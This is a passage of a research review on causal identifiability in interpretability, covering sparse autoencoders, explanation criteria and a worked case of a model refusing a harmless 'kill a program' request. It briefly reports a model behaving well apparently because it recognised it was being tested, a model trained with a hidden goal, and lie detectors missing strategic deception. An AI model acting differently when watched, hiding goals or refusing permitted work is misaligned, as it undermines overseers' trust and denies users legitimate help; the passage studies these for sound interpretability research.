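The first version has a feature for each gap, and the second has one for the average gap and one for half the difference between the gaps. Both are exact. On random digits, an average of 1.80 features are active in the first version and 1.87 in the second, so sparsity is only a weak reason to prefer the first. If the second pair always copies the first, the average gap is enough, and a sparse method would merge the two pairs into one feature.

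Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that the ambiguity can remain even if two SAEs learn identical directions, because their encoders can activate different features and still reconstruct equally well. They also give conditions under which independent training runs should nearly agree. Among other things, reconstruction must be good, no two features can always occur together, and the directions in any two observed combinations of features must be nearly perpendicular. The four directions above fail the last condition.

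In practice, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from different training runs often learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights, and found that the SAEs shared only 30% of their features. The features also depend on the SAE's size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that features from a large SAE often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one.

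### Good scores on random networks

If the training objective doesn't pick out the right features, an independent score might. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested a common one in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. A language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes an explanation of it, such as "mentions of legal terms". In a separate prompt, the model is given the explanation and some text with highlighted words, and judges whether the highlighting fits the feature, which is easy if the explanation is good.

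Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, especially with larger models, explanations of the SAE features scored about as well on the random networks as on the trained ones. As a control, they gave a trained network a new random vector each time a word appeared, and the scores fell to near chance.

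The scores therefore seem to depend heavily on structure in the text that even a random network preserves. An explanation can be accurate, because the feature does respond to a certain word, without describing anything the network learned. A different measure, the range of words a feature responds to, did separate the networks. In later layers this range was wider in the trained models, while features in the random networks still responded mostly to one or a few words.

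*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) randomized parts of the SAE instead of the network. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for targeted edits to the model, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. On artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, three of four SAE types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43% of the features.

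### Recovering concepts from how they change

Researchers in causal representation learning try to prove that a method recovers the right variables, a guarantee that SAEs lack. They assume that unknown concepts generated the data, then work out what else must be true for a method to recover those concepts, apart from harmless differences, usually in order and scale. The extra assumptions typically require the concepts to vary separately.

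If every positive review in a dataset is about food and every negative one is about films, no analysis of those reviews can separate sentiment from topic. A method might be able to separate them if the dataset also included some negative food reviews and positive film reviews.

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a method in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*. A sparse shift autoencoder takes pairs of texts and encodes the difference between their activations. For example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" involve five concepts, but only three change. Nobody has to label which three, because the autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the difference using as few changes as possible.

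To see why this can work, suppose that a third of the pairs change only sentiment, a third change only topic, and a third change both. Describing them by sentiment and topic takes 1, 1 and 2 changes, an average of 1.33. Describing them by sentiment and the sum of sentiment and topic takes 2, 1 and 2, an average of 1.67, so the correct description is sparser. If both concepts changed in every pair, by unrelated amounts, each description would take two changes every time, and sparsity could not be used to choose between them.

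The proof needs four assumptions:

1. The activations represent concepts linearly.
2. Different combinations of changes in the concepts produce different changes in the activations. This requires at least as many dimensions as changing concepts.
3. The changes in the data span every direction in the space of changing concepts.
4. For each concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed include changes to every other concept, and the sizes of the changes vary continuously.

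The fourth can hold even if all but one of the concepts change in every pair, so it doesn't require pairs that differ in only one concept.

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues tested the method on the last layer of Gemma-2-2B. The scores below measure how well the learned features correlate with the labelled concepts, where 1 is perfect. Only the probe was trained with the labels.

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Best ordinary SAE | Linear probe |
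|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs, two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The advantage is largest with correlated concepts, where the theory predicts that ordinary SAEs will perform poorly. It almost disappears for refusal. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues present the experiments as a test of the theory and don't claim that their method is better in general.

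As with probes, even a perfect score would not show that the network uses the concept. Causal representation learning can propose variables, but researchers still have to intervene to find out what those variables do.

### Blocks of coordinates

A concept may also need more than one coordinate. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that concepts such as sentiment and tense were each spread over many features, although a typical feature responded to only one concept. Steering a single feature still often affected several concepts.

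If a method recovers each concept's block of coordinates but not the individual coordinates within it, two training runs may produce different coordinates inside the same block. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) prove in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* that a causal abstraction built on those blocks still holds, as long as researchers intervene on whole blocks and update the match between blocks and concepts.

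In the running example, the block for E1 (whether the first pair is equal) consists of h1 and h2. We can replace these two coordinates with their sum and difference, and setting the block still sets E1. But if we replace h1 with h1 + h3, where h3 is a neuron from the second pair's block, then setting the original h1 to 0 means setting the new coordinate to whatever value h3 has, so the intervention no longer sets a variable to a fixed value. Zaghw and colleagues show that the invertible changes that preserve every abstraction built on the blocks are exactly those made up of invertible changes within blocks and reorderings of the coordinates.

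They also trained small autoencoders on artificial data and transferred interventions from one to another. The transfer worked in all four receiving models that reconstructed the data well enough, but six others did not meet that requirement. The theorem takes the blocks and the abstraction as given, so it doesn't help researchers find them.

### Variables as human choices

*Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective*, an essay by Reber, argues that no theorem can supply the variables, because people have to define them before any causal analysis begins. In epidemiology, for example, the question of whether obesity causes death has no definite answer until someone specifies how a person's weight would change and over what period. Likewise, "helpfulness" is a different variable from "helpfulness that avoids legal risk for the company providing the model".

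On this view, causal representation learning only replaces the choice of variables with a choice of assumptions. People still have to make that choice, and they check it by seeing whether the results look right on familiar examples. Sparse shift autoencoders, for example, recover whatever changes within each pair of inputs, and a person chooses the pairs.

Reber proposes making the choice of variables reproducible. Researchers would describe each variable in ordinary language, have a language model judge whether texts fit the description, and have people check a sample of the judgements. They would also publish this labelling procedure, which Reber considers more important than publishing the code. Anyone who disagreed with a definition of honesty could then inspect a hundred examples and propose a better definition.

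This is good advice, but it covers only part of the problem. Even people who can tell whether a text is honest can't tell by reading it whether a direction in activation space represents honesty. Results can still be objective when people choose the variables, because once someone has defined the crossed algorithm's variables and matched them to neurons, the interchange that refutes it gives the same result no matter who runs it.

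### Usefulness as the test

Google DeepMind's interpretability team takes a more practical position in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda and colleagues, 2025). They recommend judging methods by their performance on a proxy task, which is a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress towards a larger goal. By that standard, a variable is worth keeping if it helps with the proxy task.

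The team came to this view partly through their own work on SAEs. They spent much of 2024 improving reconstruction and sparsity, and later concluded that they had learned little from those scores about what SAEs could do. They learned more from proxy tasks. For example, probes built on SAE features mostly did not work better on unfamiliar data, though the team had expected them to. SAEs were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

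Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour, apparently because it recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction representing this awareness from its activations, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features worked no better.

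A proxy task can also test understanding. In one study, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked others, who didn't know the goal, to find it. Predicting the result of a new intervention is another such task, so the pragmatic view doesn't have to reduce interpretability to control.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. This is an identifiability requirement, which the pragmatic view was supposed to avoid. They interpret the failure of SAE probes on unfamiliar data as an example, because the training data did not determine which features would carry over.

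Nanda and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that a lie detector that detects only explicit admissions could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception, and advise testing on different data. The remaining disagreement is about what researchers can know in advance. A theorem specifies which assumption to check before deployment, but nobody can yet confirm assumptions like the four above for all the concepts in a large model. For now, varied tasks are often the only test, and parasite features show that a variable can pass some of them for the wrong reason.

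### Features that can't change separately

All three approaches have trouble when one feature is a function of others. For example, nobody can change total cholesterol without changing at least one of its components. In a language model, a feature for "Paris" and a feature for "city" might be related in a similar way. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) suggests that SAEs recover features best when the features are extremely sparse and don't overlap, and that when they do overlap, a specific feature tends to absorb the general one.

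SAEs commonly have more features than the layer has dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, trained one with 73,728 features for a layer with 2,304 dimensions. Many different settings of the features produce the same activation, so the features can't all be independent variables of the layer.

Suppose we want three features for the layer with m1 and m2: the first gap, the second gap and their total. The guarantee for sparse shift autoencoders doesn't apply here, because changes in the three features span only two dimensions, which violates the third assumption. If the autoencoder has room for only two features, sparsity favours the two that stay fixed most often in the data, regardless of how the network uses them. People could label the total perfectly, but the labels wouldn't show how the gaps should change when someone changes the total. Steering the total might score well on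 a task whose examples all changed the same gap, but the result would not carry over to examples that changed the other gap.

*Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) shows how to state such interventions precisely. It extends an ordinary causal model with a set of permitted combinations of values, here those in which the total equals the sum of the gaps. It also adds an operation that disconnects a variable from its usual function, so that only the constraint limits its value. Reber's essay cites these models as a remedy for the missing noise in neural networks, but their purpose is to represent relationships that aren't causal.

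For the input 1, 1, 2, 0, the gaps are 0 and 2, the total is 2, and the answer is "not alike". The table shows what happens if we set the total to 4.

| Disconnected | First gap | Second gap | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither gap | 0 | 2 | None, because the total can't be 4 |
| Second gap | 0 | 4 | Not alike |
| First gap | 2 | 2 | Alike |
| Both gaps | Any two gaps that add up to 4 | | Depends on the gaps |

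"Setting the total to 4" can therefore leave the answer unchanged or reverse it. Beckers and colleagues call the intervention ambiguous when both gaps are disconnected. In the first row, no state is permitted, so any claim about the result is trivially true.

Researchers still have to choose the variables themselves, and they have to know a constraint before they can write it down. But the framework helps them compare variables. Beckers and colleagues note that it can combine a detailed model and its abstraction in a single model, with the map between them as the constraint. Setting E1 to "unequal" is then also ambiguous, because the first gap could be 2 or 7. For small whole numbers this ambiguity is harmless, because the network gives the same answer either way. The same total, however, can lead to different answers, which is a reason to prefer E1 for explaining the network's answer.

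## What a causal explanation of a decision must satisfy

To explain why a model gave a particular answer, a researcher needs more than good variables. Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes causal information an explanation, and interpretability researchers have recently joined the debate. Three of their accounts set different requirements for studying a network.

### Three accounts of explanation

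The philosopher James Woodward (1997) argues that a good explanation shows what an outcome depends on. It places the outcome among alternatives and lets us work out what would have happened if things had been different, and it doesn't need a law of nature. Hitchcock and Woodward give the example of a formula that adds up the effects of water and fertiliser on a plant's height. The formula explains the height if it correctly predicts how much the height would change if the plant got more water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes a man who takes birth control pills and doesn't get pregnant. The pills don't explain why he isn't pregnant, because he wouldn't have got pregnant without them either.

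On this view, an explanation is deeper if it lets us answer more what-if questions about the outcome. This makes it harder to justify explaining a network by an algorithm, because we can answer every such question from the full list of weights. *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) raises the general objection that early versions of Woodward's account don't seem to show that a high-level explanation is ever better than a detailed one. The encyclopedia describes a possible reply from Woodward's later work, that details can stop mattering once we know a coarser variable. In the running example, the exact gap stops mattering once we know that the pair is unequal.

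Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, make explanation depend on what the hearer already knows. They start with a causal model and the set of situations that the hearer considers possible. A fact explains an outcome for that hearer if:

1. The outcome occurs in all of those situations.
2. Wherever the fact holds, it is enough to cause the outcome.
3. The fact contains nothing superfluous.
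4. The hearer considers it possible that the fact is true and possible that it is false.

In the running example, "the first pair is unequal" is an explanation for someone who knows that the network follows the pair algorithm and answered "not alike" but hasn't seen the input. Someone who can see the input 3, 1, 2, 2 already knows this and may need to hear about the algorithm instead. Taken literally, the definition leaves nothing to explain to a researcher who knows the weights and the input and can work out everything that follows from them, though no researcher can do that for a large model.

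Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, focus more on the network than on the hearer. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where it also matches the model's internal steps. On inputs of zeros and ones, the crossed algorithm is only behaviourally faithful to the running example's network. They also want explanations to be falsifiable, to refer to real parts of the model and to trace causes from input to output without gaps.

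Their formal definition is weaker than this, because it requires only that the explanation's intermediate values closely match the activations on some set of inputs. Such a match is observational (rung-one) evidence, so an explanation could pass by describing information that the network never uses. Elsewhere they require the causal structures to match, which researchers can check only by intervening.

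The accounts differ most on when to stop explaining. For Woodward, a deeper explanation answers more questions. For Halpern and Pearl, an explanation supplies whatever the hearer lacks, and for Ayonrinde and Jaburi, it follows the network's own steps. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation depends on people's concepts and goals. A rough explanation may be enough to steer a model, while a safety guarantee needs a more precise one. The nine criteria below draw on all three accounts and on the mistakes that interpretability researchers have found.

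### Stating the question

An explanation needs to specify the alternative that the decision is contrasted with, because the causes can depend on which alternative is chosen. Halpern and Pearl discuss a forest that had heavy rain in April and electrical storms in May and June, and burned in June. Without the rain, it would have burned in May. On their definition, the rain caused the fire to happen in June but didn't cause there to be a fire.

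The same is true of the running example, where the output on 3, 1, 2, 2 is 0.02. An unequal first pair explains why the answer was "not alike" rather than "alike". It doesn't explain why the output was 0.02 rather than 0.05, which depends on the size of the gap. To test whether an experiment fits its contrast, a researcher can check that the output measure distinguishes the two alternatives and that the second prompt produces the alternative that the first did not.

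Each variable must be defined precisely enough that an intervention setting it to a given value has only one result. In the running example, the total of the two gaps fails this requirement. We can test a variable by setting it to the same value in each way its definition allows and checking whether the outputs agree.

A researcher should also state the range of inputs over which an explanation holds. The encyclopedia compares Hooke's law, which holds only until a spring stretches too far, with Newton's law of gravitation, which holds over a much wider range. The pair algorithm likewise stops describing the network when one gap is far larger than the other. Testing inputs near and beyond the stated limits shows whether those limits are correct.

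Woodward does not think an explanation is deeper just because it applies to more systems. On this view, an explanation of one model's refusals is no worse if other models refuse for other reasons.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

The evidence must come from at least as high a rung of the causal ladder as the claim. A probe's success, for example, is observational evidence, so it can't support a claim that the network uses a property. Joshi and colleagues provide a checklist for researchers to record the rungs of their method and their claim. If the claim is on a higher rung, they should run a stronger experiment or weaken the claim.

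Researchers should test whether a component is sufficient for the behaviour and whether it is necessary, but failing the necessity test shouldn't disqualify it. Halpern and Pearl imagine two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest. If either match would have burned it down, neither was necessary, yet each arsonist alone can explain the fire. If the fire needed both matches, and the listener thinks something else, such as lightning, could also have started it, only the two arsonists together explain it. To test a network component, researchers should restore it in a corrupted run, remove it from a clean run, and remove it again while holding likely backups at their original values.

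An explanation should correctly predict the results of interventions that played no part in finding it. Otherwise, its success may be an artifact of the search. Testing it only on new inputs is not enough, as parasite features showed. For a steering vector, Joshi and colleagues suggest testing whether the effect carries over to other data and combines as expected with the model's other computations.

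Controls show how much of a result the method would have produced anyway. Researchers can repeat the search on a network with random weights, intervene on random subspaces, or search for a deliberately false algorithm, such as addition in which a carry adds 7.

The criterion researchers dispute most is that an explanation must rule out its rivals. Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that each network has a unique "ur-explanation", an ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. Méloux and colleagues found thousands of perfect explanations for tiny networks, which suggests that the usual tests can't find the ur-explanation, if it exists. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes choosing between rivals by their explanatory virtues and finds that current methods often neglect two of these, simplicity and unification. But simplicity did not single out one explanation in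 Méloux and colleagues' experiments.

Joshi and colleagues set a weaker requirement, under which a researcher can state a class of explanations that the evidence can't separate. How small the class must be depends on what the explanation is for. Knowing which subspace a concept occupies may be enough to steer a model, while editing a fact may require knowing the individual coordinates. Nanda and colleagues' pragmatic approach is even more permissive.

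### Sampling error and repeated checks

Claims about a model's general behaviour also need a margin of error. An IIA of 90% is a much less precise estimate after 100 interchanges than after 10,000. Asiaee's *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (July 2026) provides margins that stay valid when researchers check results as they come in.

The researcher first states how to draw the inputs, how to draw the interventions, and how to score each test from 0 to 1. The estimand is the average score over all inputs and interventions drawn this way. If the researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, then with probability 1 − δ the measured average is within

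√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true one. With 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, the margin is 4.3 percentage points.

This guarantee fails if the researcher keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good, because each check is another chance for the score to pass the threshold by luck. Checking a standard test at ten evenly spaced points raises the chance of at least one false alarm from 5% to about 19%.

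Asiaee instead uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value with probability 1 − δ. The simplest version divides the permitted error δ among all possible sample sizes, giving sample size n a share of 6δ/(π²n²) so that the shares add up to δ. At 1,000 tests, the margin grows from 4.3 points to 9.5, but the researcher can stop at any time.

A second version has much smaller margins when the scores vary little. For each possible average m, it imagines a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that m is wrong. After n tests, the gambler has

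K(m) = (1 + λ₁(B₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λₙ(Bₙ − m)),

where Bₜ is the score on test t and λₜ is a stake chosen from the earlier results. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The researcher can therefore reject any m for which the gambler gets that far.

Asiaee tested circuits for the two-name task in GPT-2 small by restoring their heads in corrupted runs. A circuit of 13 heads recovered an average of 97.2% of the gap between the corrupted and clean scores. The betting method could certify a recovery of at least 95% after 357 tests, while the simpler method couldn't do so within 2,000.

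A precise score can still tell us little. In another experiment, Asiaee reduced a layer of a digit-recognising network from 512 neurons to 256. He then replaced neurons' values with those produced by other images and measured how often the smaller and original networks agreed.

| Neurons kept | Agreement, 10% chance of swapping each neuron | Agreement, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Those whose activations vary most | 99.0% | 68.9% |
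| Random | 95.4% | 52.1% |

With mild swaps, even the random selection of neurons was certified as at least 90% faithful after 249 tests, so a certificate at that level is little evidence that the neurons were well chosen. The scores also fell sharply as the swaps became more severe, so a certificate has to be reported with its distribution of interventions.

Researchers who compare many candidates and report the best need a further correction, most simply dividing δ by the number of candidates. Asiaee acknowledges that the method only estimates a chosen score, so it does not show whether an explanation captures the right causal structure.

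### How published claims compare

Joshi and colleagues' pilot study of 186 published claims covers one of the nine criteria, whether each claim and its evidence are on the same rung. Its figures exclude one claim because its method had no rung.

| Gap between claim and method | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 46.5% |
| One rung | 76 | 41.1% |
| Two rungs | 23 | 12.4% |

53.5% of the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 63%. The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so a lack of space doesn't explain the rate. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, 64%, and applied papers the lowest, 35%.

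These figures depend heavily on how the claims were coded. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 did the original coding with human oversight. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, then reclassified the same claims from fixed instructions. Their rates ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%, with Opus 4.5 at 41.9% this time. All seven agreed on the rung for only about a third of the claims. The papers were also not a random sample of the field.

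The coding rules are debatable too. They place the word "encodes" on rung three, so a probing paper that uses it gets a gap of two rungs. But the checklist in the same appendix gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim that needs only rung-one evidence. The rules also place "the circuit" on rung three because the phrase suggests there is only one, although Joshi and colleagues say elsewhere that uniqueness is separate from the choice of rung. When Joshi and colleagues removed the gaps that rested only on such conventional wording, the rate fell to 47.0%.

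Joshi and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence that the findings are unreliable. One of their examples of overly strong wording comes from a paper whose findings several groups have replicated. The study does show that readers often can't tell from a claim's wording what kind of evidence supports it.

### A refusal of a harmless request

To see how the criteria work together, suppose a language model refuses to explain how to kill a frozen program, but answers when the user writes "close" instead of "kill". Its developers want to know why.

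Anyone explaining a model's refusal should first check that the model itself refused. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that interpretability explains models, while people use larger systems built around them. In a commercial product, a separate filter might have blocked the request.

If the model refused, there are at least three possible explanations. It may have mistaken the request for a harmful one. The word "kill" may have triggered the refusal directly, however the model interpreted the request. Or both may have happened, and either alone would have been enough to cause the refusal.

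A probe trained on harmful and harmless requests might classify a request as harmful based on the model's activations. That would fit the first explanation, but if the harmful requests in the training data contain more violent words, the probe may have learned to detect those words. The developers could retrain it with harmless requests that contain violent words and harmful ones that don't. Even then, the probe would not show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

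Next, they could patch the model's whole state at some layer from the "close" run into the "kill" run. If the model now answers, and the reverse patch makes it refuse, the difference between the two states at that layer determines the outcome for this pair of requests. But the state may contain both the word and a judgement of harm, so all three explanations remain possible.

To tell the explanations apart, the developers could write each one as an algorithm with two variables, one for the violent word and one for the judgement of harm. They would then look for a subspace that matches each variable and, one subspace at a time, replace its value in the "kill" run with its value from the "close" run. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

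| Swapped into the "kill" run | The judgement decides | The word decides | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement only | Answers | Refuses | Refuses |
| Word only, with the judgement held fixed | Refuses | Answers | Refuses |
| Both | Answers | Answers | Answers |

Each explanation predicts a different pattern, and the double swap detects the case where either variable alone is enough. The next table shows how fully each method meets the nine criteria.

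| Criterion | Probe | Patching the whole state | Swapping the algorithm's variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated contrast | Harmful or harmless requests in general | Refusing or answering this request | Refusing or answering this request |
| Clear variables | Only if the examples separate harm from violent words | No, the state may mix them | Yes, if the subspaces are right |
| Rung of the evidence | One | Two, and three for this run | Two, and three for this run |
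| Necessity and sufficiency | Neither | Both, for the whole state | Both, if they also swap in reverse |
| Predicts new interventions | No | No | Yes, if they hold some kinds back |
| Controls to run | Shuffled labels | Random locations | Random weights, random subspaces, false algorithms |
| Rivals ruled out | None of the three | None of the three | Up to two of the three |
| Range of inputs | The labelled requests | One pair of requests | The sampled requests |
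| Statistical error | Margin on the accuracy | None for an exact rerun | Margin on the IIA |

Even if the swaps clearly favour the first explanation, the subspace for the judgement could be a parasite feature. To check, the developers could remove it and see whether the model stops refusing requests that really are harmful. They could then run the same search for a false algorithm, such as one in which refusal depends on the length of the request. The swaps would also rule out only the rival explanations the developers had thought of. The model might instead be responding to a guess about the user's intentions, which usually goes along with a judgement of harm.

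The swaps would also cover only a narrow range of inputs. The developers would need to repeat them on many harmless requests and report the margin of error before saying that the model refuses such requests because it misclassifies them as harmful.

### Explanations that change only the input

The developers could also have stayed outside the model and rewritten the request. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, automate this approach. They argue that explanations in terms of neurons and circuits often don't give people what they need, and instead draw a causal graph that leads from the text through familiar concepts to the model's answer. The method has four steps:

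1. The model classifies a set of texts, for example as descriptions of migraine, sinusitis or influenza.
2. It proposes concepts that distinguish the classes, such as sensitivity to light, and labels each text with the classes that each concept supports.
3. It rewrites each text repeatedly, trying to change one concept at a time. The method keeps a rewrite only if the intended concept changed and no more than one or two others did.
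4. A causal discovery algorithm that allows loops infers a graph from the original and rewritten texts.

The rewrites supply combinations of concepts that rarely occur in the original texts, which helps with a general problem in causal discovery. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues tested the method with three models on diagnosis, film reviews and choosing the better of two answers. The concepts with arrows into the model's answer predicted that answer 2 to 8 percentage points better than other sets of concepts did on average.

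This is limited support for a causal graph. The comparison is on rung one, because it tests how well the concepts predict the answer, not whether changing the concepts changes the answer as the graph implies. The alternatives also include much smaller sets of concepts, which makes their average easier to beat. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only direct connections, not longer chains, and that the model labels the concepts, writes the new texts and judges the results, so its errors can carry over from one step to the next. Nothing shows that the model computes these concepts when it classifies a text without being asked about them.

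Rewriting the prompt works even when a model's internals are inaccessible, and it is often enough to answer the user's question. If changing "kill" to "close" gets an answer, the user learns how to rephrase the request, which may be the fact they lacked, in Halpern and Pearl's terms. But the rewrite changes both the word and anything the model infers from it, so the result is the same under all three explanations of the refusal. To fix the problem without making the model answer harmful requests, developers need to know which explanation is right, and they have to intervene inside the model to find out.
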